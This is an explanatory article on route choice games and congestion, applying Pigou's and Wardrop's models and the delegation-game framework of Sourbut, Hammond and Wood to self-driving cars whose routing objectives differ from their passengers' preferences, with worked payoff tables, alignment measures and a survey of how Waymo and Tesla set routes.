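# Route choice and congestion among self-driving cars whose objectives differ from their passengers'

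## What is a route choice game, and who plays it when the car drives itself?

A route choice game is a mathematical model of traffic in which each player picks a route and roads get slower as more players use them. It belongs to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and traffic engineers use these models to explain how a road network can work badly even though every driver chooses sensibly. The models also apply to self-driving cars, but the person who sits through the delay may no longer be the one who picks the route.

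The players in a game are whoever makes the choices. A player's payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. Where only time matters, the payoff is the negative of the travel time, so a shorter trip has a higher payoff. A dominant choice is one that is best for a player whatever the others do. Many games have no dominant choice, and theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable in that narrow sense but can still be bad for every player. Welfare, the average payoff of a group, measures how good or bad the result is for that group.

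### Two roads and a thousand drivers

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou used an example of two roads to show that letting drivers choose their own routes can waste time. In the usual modern version, 1,000 drivers want to get from A to B. The wide road always takes 1 minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers are on it, so it takes 0.1 minutes with 100 drivers and 1 minute with all 1,000.

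With only 1,000 drivers, the narrow road can never take longer than a minute. It is at least as fast as the wide road whatever the other drivers do, so it is a dominant choice for each driver. All 1,000 therefore take it, and their one-minute trips total 1,000 driver-minutes while the wide road stays empty.

Could they do better? With x drivers on the narrow road, the total time is

x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x) · 1.

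An even split gives 250 + 500 = 750 driver-minutes, the lowest possible total. Moving 100 drivers in either direction raises it to 760. The even split increases welfare, the average payoff, from −1 minute to −0.75.

The change makes no one worse off. The 500 drivers on the wide road still take a minute, and the other 500 get there in half the time. But the split is not stable, because any driver on the wide road could switch and arrive in 0.501 minutes.

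John Glen Wardrop, a British transport researcher, distinguished these two traffic patterns in 1952. In a user equilibrium, no traveller can shorten their trip if only they switch routes, which here means everyone takes the narrow road. The system optimum has the lowest total travel time, which here is the even split.

The two differ because drivers don't bear the delay they cause to others. Suppose 500 drivers are on the narrow road and one more joins. The newcomer's own trip takes 0.501 minutes, and each of the other 500 loses a thousandth of a minute, which adds up to half a minute. This extra delay that one vehicle causes to all the others is its marginal cost. The newcomer therefore adds 1.001 minutes to the group's total time, compared with exactly 1 on the wide road. The total would be lower if the 501st driver took the wide road, even though the narrow road is nearly twice as fast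 for that driver. When all 1,000 drivers are on the narrow road, each delays the others by a total of 0.999 minutes, about as long as the trip itself takes.

The price of anarchy is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. In Pigou's example it is 1,000/750, or 4/3, so drivers spend a third more time travelling than they need to. A ratio of 1 would mean that drivers choosing their own routes do as well as any planner could. The ratio varies between networks.

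### A few cars, or a stream of traffic

The definition refers to the worst equilibrium because a game can have several. If 999 drivers take the narrow road and one takes the wide road, the driver on the wide road takes a minute and would still take a minute after switching. That driver gains nothing by switching, so this is also an equilibrium. With a thousand drivers, its total of 999.001 driver-minutes is only slightly less than the 1,000 driver-minutes when everyone takes the narrow road.

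With four cars, one car's choice between two equally fast roads can matter a good deal. Suppose the wide road always takes one minute, and the narrow road takes a quarter of a minute for each car on it. If all four cars take the narrow road, their total travel time is 4 car-minutes. If three take it and the fourth takes the wide road, the total is 3.25. In both cases, no car gains by switching. The lowest possible total is 3 car-minutes, with two cars on each road. The fourth car's trip therefore takes one minute on either road, but taking the wide road removes three quarters of the avoidable delay.

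The American economist Robert Rosenthal began the formal study of route choice games with a finite number of players in 1973. He proved that every such game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which each player picks one route rather than choosing at random among several. His method also shows that if drivers switch one at a time, always to a faster route, they must eventually stop switching.

Models in Wardrop's tradition instead treat traffic as a continuous flow, so one car is too small to change the travel time on any road. On Pigou's roads, the equilibrium with a single car on the wide road disappears and only the fully crowded one remains. Flow models suit a city at rush hour, where no single commuter makes a measurable difference, while small games are more useful to an analyst who needs to follow how each car chooses its route and affects every other car. A company that routes hundreds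 of cars at once fits neither kind of model well, since it can shift traffic on a road by itself.

### The passenger and the car

In Pigou's example, the driver both chooses the road and sits through the delay. With a self-driving car, the car can choose the road while the passenger sits through the delay. In economists' terms, the passenger is the principal, the person on whose behalf the choice is made, and the car or its routing software is the agent, the system that makes the choice.

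In a delegation game, agents play on behalf of principals, and each outcome has one payoff for every agent and another for every principal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) develops the idea as a general model of several AI systems acting for several people, and one of its examples has two cars and two routes. With self-driving cars, each outcome has two measures of welfare, one for the cars and one for the passengers, and these can diverge.

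An invented variant of Pigou's roads shows how. Suppose the software in all 1,000 cars counts the narrow road as half a minute longer than it is, perhaps to penalize an awkward junction that passengers don't mind. With x cars on the narrow road, the software scores that road as x/1000 + 0.5 and the wide one as 1. The cars can then settle at 500 on each. Every car's trip scores 1, the same as in the original example, where all the cars took the narrow road. But the passengers, who care only about time, now average three quarters of a minute, which is the system optimum, even though the cars have the wrong objective.

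That improvement was luck. If the penalty were raised to a full minute, the wide road would become the dominant choice for every car. All 1,000 would take it, and their passengers would again spend 1,000 minutes in total. To tell whether a passenger is worse off because the car's objective differs from theirs, you need to know how it differs and what the other cars are doing.

So it matters who sets the objective. The passenger might set it by asking for the fastest route or one without tolls. The car's maker might set it in the software for every vehicle it sells. A fleet operator might set it to benefit its whole business. Who sets it today depends mostly on whether the passenger owns the car.

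### Who sets the route today

In a driverless taxi, the passenger names the destination and the company's software chooses the route. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tells riders in its *Fully autonomous FAQs* that its technology decides the route "all on its own". The rider sees the planned route as a line on a map. On its help pages, Waymo adds that the best route for its cars may differ from the one a human driver would take, and that a car might reroute to avoid a busy intersection or after missing a turn. Waymo bases the fare on the most direct route, so a detour generally makes the trip longer without raising the fare.

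In September 2025, Waymo had a page that listed construction zones, the boundaries of its territory, traffic "and more" as factors in choosing a route. By May 2026, it had removed that sentence. A passenger in a hurry would also care about traffic, but a territory boundary is the operator's constraint, and the passenger might well prefer the road on the other side of it.

Freeway trips illustrate this division of power. In November 2025, Waymo began offering them to some public riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). It said at the time that riders could get a freeway trip when that route was "meaningfully faster" (KQED, *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*). The company later paused freeway driving to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and began bringing it back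 in Phoenix on July 29, 2026 (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

Access to freeway routes depends on an interest list. Waymo warns in *Freeway routes* that even riders with access will not always get the freeway, and that a car may leave it because of heavy traffic. It recommends checking the route and estimated arrival time before hailing. A passenger who dislikes the route can then decline the ride, but cannot choose among routes. There is also no driver to ask for a quick change, so the rider has to go through the app or the support line, as Motor1 pointed out.

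Tesla's driverless taxis work similarly. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), for a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, describes how to enter a destination, check the fare and waiting time, and start the ride. Riders can change the destination on the way or ask the car to pull over, but the guide includes no step for choosing a route.

These taxis don't quite fit the formal model. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood pair each principal with one agent and leave other arrangements to future work, but an operator's routing system serves many passengers at once, as well as the operator.

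The person inside a privately owned car has much more control over the route. Tesla's *Maps and Navigation*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes a screen that offers up to three routes with their travel times. If the driver picks none of them, the car takes the fastest. The driver can decline a proposed detour, or set how many minutes it must save before the system may reroute. Settings described in another edition of the chapter let the driver rule out ferries and highways, and avoid tolls where possible. The options vary by region and vehicle, and the choice of three routes requires a paid data connection.

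The system that then drives the route, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), needs a driver who watches the road throughout. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells the driver to be ready to take over and says the driver can override the system at any time. In delegation-game terms, the driver is a principal who can also act, another case that Sourbut, Hammond and Wood leave for later. When the driver enters no destination, the car chooses where to go by following the path it estimates is most probable, or it suggests a destination.

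Defaults matter because many people never change them. A car that takes the fastest route unless told otherwise behaves like one of Pigou's drivers, and it may serve its owner faithfully while adding to congestion on the narrow road. Brown and Das (2026), in *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities*, cite earlier observations that self-driving systems often copy the selfish route choices of human drivers. Their paper is mainly about a method for reducing congestion, so its support for this claim is second-hand, but Tesla's default is consistent with it.

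Owners may be losing some control over the route, though. Version 15 of Tesla's software, which began reaching its first customers in November 2026, plans the start and end of a trip with a model that learns from the route preferences of the whole fleet. Tesla intends to extend this to the entire route in later releases, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). The release notes, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), mention only "route preference data from the fleet" and don't explain what happens when an owner's preferences differ from those of other owners. By contrast, Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, suggests routes based on the driver's own earlier trips, and Google lets drivers switch that off.

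Elon Musk said Tesla had 1.7 million paying customers for its driving system in early December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Not all of them have version 15, and some have older cars that may never get it. Still, a preference learned from the fleet could guide many cars that belong to different people.

A privately owned car may also serve as a company's taxi. Tesla now plans to let customers' cars drive without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of its own taxi fleet and inside the areas where that fleet operates (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Someone who lends a car to the fleet would own the agent without being its passenger, while Tesla would run the operation.

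## Why can two self-driving cars reach a jam that neither passenger wants?

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* opens with two self-driving cars, each carrying one passenger. Each car can take the autobahn (A) or the beachfront road (B). Its software scores a trip by speed and comfort, giving the autobahn 6 points and the beachfront 2. If both cars choose the same road, they slow each other down, and each loses 3 points on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The example is deliberately simplified, since two cars wouldn't jam a real autobahn.

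In the names of the outcomes, the first letter is the first car's route. AB therefore means that the first car is on the autobahn and the second is on the beachfront. The cars score the outcomes like this:

| Outcome | First car | Second car | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AB | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| BA | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| BB | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why both cars take the autobahn

If the second car takes the autobahn, the first car scores 3 by joining it and 2 by taking the beachfront. If the second car takes the beachfront, the first scores 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. The autobahn scores higher in both cases, so it is the first car's dominant choice. It is also the second car's, because the two cars have identical scoring rules. Both therefore take the autobahn and score 3 each, and this outcome, AA, is the only Nash equilibrium.

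The cars' welfare is then 3, although 4 was possible. Their welfare regret, which is the highest possible welfare minus the welfare reached, is therefore 1.

As on Pigou's narrow road, neither car's score includes the delay it causes the other. The second car scores one point more by joining the first on the autobahn than by taking the beachfront, but doing so lowers the first car's score by three points.

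Better forecasting wouldn't prevent the jam. A car that could predict the other's route perfectly would still take the autobahn, because the autobahn scores higher for it whichever route the other takes. Each car can therefore choose its route using only its own scores.

### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

The jam resembles the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which sensible individual choices lead to a bad result. Two suspects in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both confessed. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) requires that both players prefer the result when both cooperate (here, by staying silent) to the result when neither does.

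The cars' game fails this condition. Cooperating would mean giving up the autobahn, and if both cars did that, they would meet on the beachfront and score 0. In AB and BA, one car rises from 3 to 6 while the other falls to 2, so no outcome is better for both cars than the jam. The suspects both have to give way to do better, but only one of the cars should, and it loses a point by doing so. On Pigou's roads, by contrast, drivers could move to the wide road without losing any time.

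Changing the numbers wouldn't make the game a prisoner's dilemma, as long as there are two cars and two roads that get worse as they fill. In a prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who stays silent does better if the other stays silent too. For the road game to match, a car on the beachfront would have to do better when the other car joined it, but congestion makes it do worse.

Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How individuals learn to take turns*, called this game the "2-person route choice game". They defined it by the order of its payoffs, from best to worst: being alone on the fast road, sharing the fast road, being alone on the slow road and sharing the slow road. The cars' scores of 6, 3, 2 and 0 fit that order. An earlier catalogue of two-player games had listed it as number 7, but it had no commonly known name and had almost been forgotten.

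Part of the reason, as Helbing and colleagues explain, is that game theorists often replaced payoffs with ranks from 1 to 4. Individual and collective interests conflict in this game only if the two payoffs from splitting up add to more than twice the payoff from sharing the autobahn. The cars meet that condition, because 6 + 2 is more than 2 × 3. With ranks, the sum is 4 + 2, which equals 2 × 3, and the conflict disappears. The size of the payoffs therefore matters as well as their order. If a car alone on the autobahn scored less than 4 instead of 6, sharing the autobahn would give the two cars their highest combined payoff, even with the jam.

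Although no single outcome is better than the jam for both cars, both could do better on average by tossing a coin. Suppose a fair coin decides which car takes the autobahn and which takes the beachfront. Each car then has an equal chance of scoring 6 or 2, an average of 4, which is more than it gets in the jam. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood list AA among the outcomes that can't be improved for one car without hurting the other, but that is true only if the cars must pick one of the four outcomes rather than toss a coin.

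Both cars have to act on the same coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players with linked choices can reach some average payoffs that players who randomize separately cannot. If the two cars randomize separately with the same odds, they do best by each taking the autobahn 80% of the time. They still meet there in 64% of cases and on the beachfront in another 4%, and each gets an average payoff of only 3.2.

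The result of the toss must also bind both cars, because the loser could score 3 instead of 2 by taking the autobahn anyway.

### What the passengers would choose

The passengers' payoffs are different:

| Outcome | First passenger | Second passenger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| AB | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| BA | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| BB | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood call these preferences "more idiosyncratic" than the cars' and give no formula for them, but the numbers fit a simple one. The first passenger gets 4 points from the beachfront and 3 from the autobahn, and loses 1 if the cars share a road. This passenger might like the view and not much mind traffic. The second passenger gets 6 from the autobahn and 3 from the beachfront, and loses 3 if the cars share a road. This passenger might be in a hurry.

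BA is the best outcome for both passengers, so they have no reason to compete. The first has the scenic road to themselves, and the second has the fast one. If they had to share a road, they would disagree about which one, since the first would choose the beachfront and the second the autobahn.

The cars' objectives conflict because each car does best when it is alone on the autobahn. They would average 6 if both could have that outcome at once, but they can't, and the best average they can reach is 4. Both passengers like the same outcome best, so they can get their full average of 5.

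The conflict comes from the cars' objectives. The first car's software assigns the autobahn three times the value of the beachfront, although its passenger prefers the beachfront. The car therefore takes a road its own passenger doesn't want and congests it for the other passenger, who does. In the jam, the passengers average 2.5 when they could average 5.

Averaging the passengers' points gives a point for one the same value as a point for the other, which people can reasonably dispute. That dispute doesn't affect the conclusion here, because each passenger does better in BA than in the jam.

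### Repairing one thing at a time

The table below gives the results of several fixes that might change the outcome from AA to BA. These results are calculations from the two sets of payoffs, not findings of the paper.

| Repair | Where the cars end up | First passenger | Second passenger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | AA | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| The cars cooperate on their own scores | AB or BA | 3 or 4 | 3 or 6 | 3 or 5 |
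| Both cars adopt their passengers' payoffs | BA, or less securely AB | 4 or 3 | 6 or 3 | 5 or 3 |
| Only the first car adopts its passenger's payoffs | BA | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Only the second car adopts its passenger's payoffs | AA or AB | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2.5 or 3 |
| Only the second car does so, and the cars cooperate | AB | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the cars keep their objectives but cooperate to get the highest average of their own scores, they will split up. AB and BA both give the cars an average of 4, so the cars have no reason to prefer either. The passengers, however, average 5 in BA and only 3 in AB, which is barely more than in the jam. In AB, the passenger who likes the view is alone on the autobahn, while the passenger in a hurry is on the beachfront and no better off than in the jam.

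Tossing a coin was a fair solution for the cars, but it would leave the passengers with an average of 4. Half the time, it would send both passengers down the wrong road, even though neither had asked to use the other's road.

Now suppose each car adopts its own passenger's payoffs and the cars don't cooperate. BA is then an equilibrium, because the first passenger would drop from 4 to 2 if the first car switched, and the second would drop from 6 to 0 if the second car did. AB is also an equilibrium, because the definition requires only that neither car gain by switching alone. Both passengers get 3 at AB. The first would still get 3 if the first car moved to the beachfront, and the second would still get 3 if the second car moved to the autobahn.

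But AB is only a weak equilibrium, meaning a car can switch roads alone without losing anything. BA is strict, because either car would do worse by switching alone. The difference matters if there is any doubt about what the other car will do. Suppose the cars are heading for AB, and the first car's software assigns a 10% chance to the second car taking the autobahn instead. The first passenger can then expect 2.9 points on the autobahn and 3.1 on the beachfront, so the car should switch. If the second car's software assigns a 10% chance to the first car taking the beachfront, the second passenger can expect 3.3 points on the autobahn and 2.7 on the beachfront, so that car should switch too.

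Even the smallest doubt has this effect. In BA, no amount of doubt gives either car a reason to switch. The beachfront is at least as good for the first passenger whatever the second car does, and the autobahn is at least as good for the second passenger whatever the first car does. The German economist Reinhard Selten built a formal test on this idea in 1975. An equilibrium passes if it survives a tiny chance that players make a choice they didn't intend, which BA does and AB doesn't.

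Leaving AB also leads to BA. If the first car switches to the beachfront, the second passenger has to share that road and gets 0, so the second car moves to the autobahn. If the second car switches first, the first passenger is stuck in a jam and gets 2, so the first car moves to the beachfront. Two cars that shared their passengers' preferences would therefore probably settle on BA without communicating. The passengers would probably do the same if they drove themselves, so in this example the jam comes from handing over the choice of route.

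Only one of the cars needs correcting. If the first car adopts its passenger's payoffs and the second keeps its original scores, the second still takes the autobahn, its dominant choice. The first passenger would get 2 by joining it there and 4 on the beachfront, so the first car takes the beachfront. BA is therefore the only equilibrium. This makes the outcome more certain than correcting both cars would, because the second car's original scores rule out AB.

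If only the second car changes, its passenger gains nothing. The first car still takes the autobahn, and the second passenger gets 3 whether their car joins it there or takes the beachfront, so their car's choice no longer matters to them. If their car takes the beachfront, the first passenger gains a point.

The second passenger's loss therefore comes from the first passenger's car. The second car's scores differ from its passenger's payoffs only in AB (2 instead of 3), and it already takes the road that passenger would choose. The second passenger could adjust every setting or buy a different car and still end up in the jam. Correcting the first car would give the second passenger 3 more points and the first passenger 2 more. Here, the first passenger's gain is reason enough to make the change. But if the change were expensive enough to put the first passenger off, the second passenger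 would have no say, despite having more to gain.

Combining two partial repairs can leave a passenger worse off than using just one. Suppose only the second car adopts its passenger's payoffs, and the two cars then cooperate to maximize their average score. AB now averages 4.5, from scores of 6 and 3, while BA still averages 4, so the two options are no longer tied and the cars always choose AB. The second passenger always gets 3 points, but would have averaged 4.5 if the cars had cooperated using their original scores and broken the tie with a coin toss.

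Correcting the second car's score to better match its passenger's preferences leaves that passenger worse off. The corrected score shows that the beachfront isn't so bad for the second passenger, so the cooperating cars send the second car there. This clears the autobahn for the first passenger, who would rather take the beachfront.

### Control, cooperation and their causes

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood describe two problems in the example. A control problem arises when an agent fails to act in line with its principal's objective, as when a car takes a road its passenger doesn't want. A cooperation problem arises when agents fail to reach a good result together, which can happen even if each serves its own principal well.

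Problems of control and of cooperation can each come from alignment or from capability. For control, the relevant kind of alignment is individual alignment, which is how closely a car's preferences match those of its own passenger. For cooperation, it is collective alignment, which is how closely the preferences of several players match one another. Capability is how well the cars pursue their objectives, whatever those are. The paper later measures all of these numerically, but its route examples already show how the causes differ.

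The first car takes the autobahn, which is the right choice under its own objective, although its passenger prefers the scenic beachfront. This is a control problem caused by poor alignment.

One example of a control problem caused by poor capability is a second car that takes the beachfront because it can't calculate the best route accurately. The harm from this error depends on the first car's objective. If the first car has the wrong objective and takes the autobahn, the second passenger gets 3 with or without the error, and the first passenger gains a point because the jam clears. If the first car's objective is corrected and it takes the beachfront, as its passenger wants, the same error reduces the second passenger's payoff from 6 to 0.

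If the first car misjudged the roads and took the beachfront by accident, the result would be BA, the best outcome for both passengers. If an engineer then improved its route calculations without changing its objective, the jam would return, so greater capability helps a passenger only if the car's objective is something the passenger wants.

Cooperation between the cars faces an alignment problem, because their objectives clash when each wants the autobahn to itself, and a capability problem, because they may not plan and communicate well enough to avoid congestion. Communication alone wouldn't be enough in this game. A car that announces it will take the beachfront would still do better on the autobahn, and a car that hears the announcement has even more reason to take the autobahn. The cars would need binding promises or a way for one to pay the other for the road. Compared with the jam,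 a car alone on the autobahn gains 3 points and the one that gives way loses 1, so any payment between 1 and 3 points would leave both better off. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood include commitments, norms and institutions among the means of cooperating, and tolls, turn-taking and shared signals would also qualify.

Matching objectives wouldn't be enough on their own either. If both cars aimed for the highest combined score, each would be willing to give up the autobahn. But if they had no way to decide which one should, both might head for the beachfront and score nothing.

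If two cars can sign a binding agreement, one could say either that they are playing the same game more capably or that they are playing a different game in which signing is one of the moves. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood acknowledge this in a note on the prisoner's dilemma. They write that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that players with better means of cooperating would not have been facing a true one. For their own analysis, they keep the game fixed and treat any means of reaching a better outcome as a capability. This separates the conflict between the cars' objectives from how well the cars deal with it.

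They conclude that good outcomes for the principals generally require solving all of these problems. In their own example, correcting one car's objective was enough to reach the best outcome without any cooperation, but only because the two passengers wanted different roads. If both passengers' preferences exactly matched their cars' objectives, there would be no control problem, but the cars would still end up in the jam. They also prove that the loss can be much worse in other cases of this kind. In a prisoner's dilemma between agents that share their principals' preferences perfectly and make no mistakes, the welfare loss at the only equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to the entire gap between the best and worst possible welfare.

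They also prove that fully capable agents always reach the highest welfare by their own scores, though, as in AB, this may do little for the passengers. If each agent also shares its principal's preferences, no other outcome is better for one principal without being worse for another. Even then, the principals' average may not be the highest possible, because the agents' scores may give one principal more weight than another. For example, suppose two passengers both want the autobahn to themselves, and we double every score in the first car's software. That car's preferences stay the same, because doubling doesn't change the order or proportions of the scores. But AB now averages 7 for the cars and BA only 5, so cars that cooperate perfectly will give the first passenger the empty autobahn on every trip.

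## How much of the loss comes from wrong objectives and how much from poor coordination?

In the jam, the two passengers average 2.5 points when they could average 5. The first car has the wrong objective, and the two cars also coordinate poorly even when judged by their own scores. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* separates these causes with four measures: individual alignment, individual capability, collective alignment and collective capability. It uses them in formulas that bound how much the principals (here, the passengers) can lose.

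Sourbut, Hammond and Wood work through the two-car game in an appendix, using a method that gives tidy numbers. The method from their experiments gives slightly different ones. Unless credited to the appendix, the figures for the two-car game are calculated from its payoffs and are not findings of the paper.

### Putting preferences on one scale

Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because doubling all of a car's scores, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change its preferences. So the first step is to give every player's scores the same centre and size.

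In the experiments, this means subtracting the player's mean score over all outcomes from each score, then dividing the results by their Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

The first car scores 3, 6, 2 and 0 in AA, AB, BA and BB, with a mean of 2.75. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.25, 3.25, −0.75 and −2.75. The squares of these differences add up to 18.75, and dividing each difference by the square root of that sum, 4.33, gives the normalised scores. This divisor, called the player's magnitude, measures how much the outcomes differ for that player. The second car's magnitude is also 4.33. The first passenger's is only 1.41, because their payoffs all lie between 2 and 4, and the second passenger's is 4.24.

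| Outcome | First car | First passenger | Second car | Second passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.06 | −0.71 | 0.06 | 0 |
| AB | 0.75 | 0 | −0.17 | 0 |
| BA | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| BB | −0.64 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.71 |

### Each car and its own passenger

Individual alignment is one minus half the distance between the car's normalised scores and its passenger's:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ · ‖passenger − car‖.

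The distance is again a Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each outcome. It is 0 for identical preferences and 2 for exactly opposite ones, so alignment runs from 1 down to 0.

The distance is 1.53 for the first car and 0.20 for the second, which gives alignments of about 0.24 and 0.90. These values fit the earlier diagnosis that the first car is the one that needs correcting.

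The first car's alignment of 0.24 means that it is a little worse for this passenger than a car with unrelated preferences, not that it is "a quarter aligned". With this shift and scale, the distance depends only on the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of zero gives an alignment of 0.29, and the first car's correlation is −0.16.

The appendix to *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* centres the scores on the midpoint between the highest and lowest, and measures size by the largest value. That gives alignments of 1/3 and 5/6. The order is the same, but the numbers depend on a choice that the theory leaves partly open. The paper recommends against using the appendix's norm in general, because under it preferences that are not fully opposite can count as maximally misaligned.

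These calculations include all outcomes, even BB, which neither car would bring about by choice. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood considered giving weight only to equilibria but decided against it, because which equilibria occur depends on how capable the agents are, and they wanted a measure of preferences that doesn't change with skill.

Individual capability measures that skill. Given what the other car does, a car has a worst and a best possible score, and its capability is the fraction of the range between them that it achieves. If the second car is on the autobahn, the first can score 3 by joining it or 2 by taking the beachfront. If the first car took the autobahn nine times out of ten, it would average 2.9, so its capability would be 0.9. In the jam, both cars make their best choice, so both have a capability of 1.

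Because the measure is relative, a small mistake can count as much as a large one. The first car loses 1 point by taking the beachfront if the other car is on the autobahn and 6 points otherwise, but its capability is 0 in both cases.

Cars that cooperate also pose a difficulty for the measure of capability. In AB, the second car gives way and scores 2 when it could have scored 3. Under a literal reading of the definition, it has no capability, although a cooperative car should give way. The measure makes sense only for cars that act on their own account, and Sourbut, Hammond and Wood do assume separate observations of agents acting alone and acting together when they estimate capability from data.

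### The two cars as a group

Collective alignment compares each player with an imaginary one who cares only about the group's total. The imaginary player's scores are the sum of everyone's centred scores divided by the sum of the players' magnitudes. Collective alignment is one minus the average distance from each real player to the imaginary one, where players with larger magnitudes count for more.

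The two cars have equal magnitudes, so the scores of their imaginary player are the average of their own: 0.06, 0.29, 0.29 and −0.64. Each car is 0.65 away from this player, which gives the cars a collective alignment of about 0.35. The first passenger is 0.75 away from the passengers' imaginary player and the second is 0.25 away. Their magnitudes give them weights of one quarter and three quarters, so their weighted average distance is 0.375 and their collective alignment is about 0.63.

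So the passengers' preferences conflict less than their cars' objectives do. Both passengers like BA best, but the passengers' figure is still well below 1 because the measure also reflects disagreements about the other outcomes.

A second formula in the paper uses collective alignment to limit the gap between ideal welfare, where every player gets their favourite outcome at once, and the best welfare available. For the cars, ideal welfare is 6 and the best available is 4. The formula allows a gap of at most 2.4 to 2.8, depending on a constant explained below, so some outcome must give the cars an average of at least 3.2. The formula doesn't establish whether the cars will reach that outcome.

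Players may lose most of the welfare available to them even if they want nearly the same thing. The paper proves this with the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum from a list. Both receive roughly the lower sum, and whoever named it gets a small bonus at the other's expense. Each player gains by going slightly below the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest sum on the list. As the list gets longer, the bonus becomes smaller relative to the sums, so collective alignment approaches 1, but the share of welfare that the players lose also approaches 1.

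Collective capability measures how well the players overcome such incentives. For cars that make no individual errors, it is 0 if they do no better than their worst equilibrium and 1 if they reach the highest possible welfare, as measured by their own scores. In the jam, the cars get their equilibrium average of 3, so their collective capability is 0. A binding coin toss between AB and BA would raise it to 1.

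### Whose preferences count for more

Cars with perfect alignment and capability guarantee their passengers only a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which neither passenger could do better without the other doing worse. If another outcome were better for one passenger and no worse for the other, the same would be true for their cars, and the cars' average would be higher. That is impossible because the cars have already reached their highest average.

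In *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*, a blog post about the paper, Sourbut (2024) recalls that the team expected perfect alignment and perfect cooperation to guarantee the best result for the principals (here, the passengers), but could prove only Pareto optimality. Guaranteeing the best result also requires calibration, which means that the cars' joint welfare weights people in the same proportions as the passengers' welfare does.

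If both passengers share the cars' preferences, but the first is on the way to hospital and has three times as much at stake, AB gives the first passenger 18 and the second 2, an average of 10. BA gives each of them 6. Because the cars treat the two passengers equally, their own scores average 4 either way, so even cars that cooperate perfectly have no reason to prefer AB and might well send the patient along the beachfront.

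The calibration check divides each passenger's magnitude by their car's. If the ratios are equal, the weights match. In the two-car game, the ratios are 0.33 for the first passenger and 0.98 for the second, so relative to the second passenger, the first counts for about three times as much in the cars' joint welfare as in the passengers' own.

Miscalibrated weights do harm when passengers want different outcomes. Here BA is best for both passengers, so perfectly aligned and cooperative cars would choose it with any positive weights.

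How much weight the first passenger should get is a separate question. According to a note in the appendix, a small magnitude might mean that the person's preferences about these roads matter less, or that they would be cheap to compensate. Neither reading follows from the mathematics, and we can't tell from the payoffs which is right.

### A limit on the passengers' loss

Theorem 1 in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* combines these quantities into an upper limit on the principals' welfare regret. With hats for the passengers and plain letters for the cars, it is

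ŵ_max − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r* · [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w_max − w₀)] + R.

On the left is the passengers' welfare regret, where "max" marks the highest welfare available. On the right:

- The first term is the loss from misalignment. There are n passengers, m̂ᵢ is a passenger's magnitude and IAᵢ is the alignment of that passenger's car.
- The second term limits the cars' own welfare regret. Here w₀ is the cars' welfare in their worst equilibrium, w_ε is the worst that can happen once they make errors of the size their individual capabilities allow, and CC is their collective capability. The factor r*, which lies between the smallest and largest calibration ratios, converts the result into passengers' units.
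- R is a remainder that depends on miscalibration and on conflict among the cars. With a suitable r*, it disappears if all the ratios are equal or the cars are perfectly aligned with each other.

The largest gap between two sets of normalised scores in any single outcome is at most K times the distance between the two sets. With the Euclidean norm, K = 1 is always large enough. In a game with four outcomes, K can be as low as 0.87 because centred scores add up to zero.

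In the two-car game, the misalignment term is 2K · (1.41 · 0.76 + 4.24 · 0.10), or about 3.01K. The cars make no errors and have a collective capability of 0, so the bracket in the second term is 4 − 3 = 1.

For the remainder, compare the jam with BA, where the first car would lose 1 point and the second would gain 3:

R = ½ · [(0.33 − r*) · (−1) + (0.98 − r*) · 3] = 1.31 − r*.

The last two terms therefore add up to 1.31 for any value of r*. Setting r* to 0.65, the passengers' total magnitude divided by the cars', splits that sum evenly between the two terms.

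| Quantity | Value in the two-car game |
|---|---|
| Misalignment term | 2.61 to 3.01 |
| Cars' own welfare regret, converted | 0.65 |
| Remainder | 0.65 |
| Limit on the passengers' regret | 3.9 to 4.3 |
| Actual regret in the jam | 2.5 |
| Regret in the worst outcome, BB | 3.5 |

The theorem holds but is no use here, because its limit on the passengers' average loss is 3.9 points or more, and they can't lose more than 3.5 on average whatever the cars do. The appendix's choice of norm lowers the limit to 3.67, which is still above 3.5.

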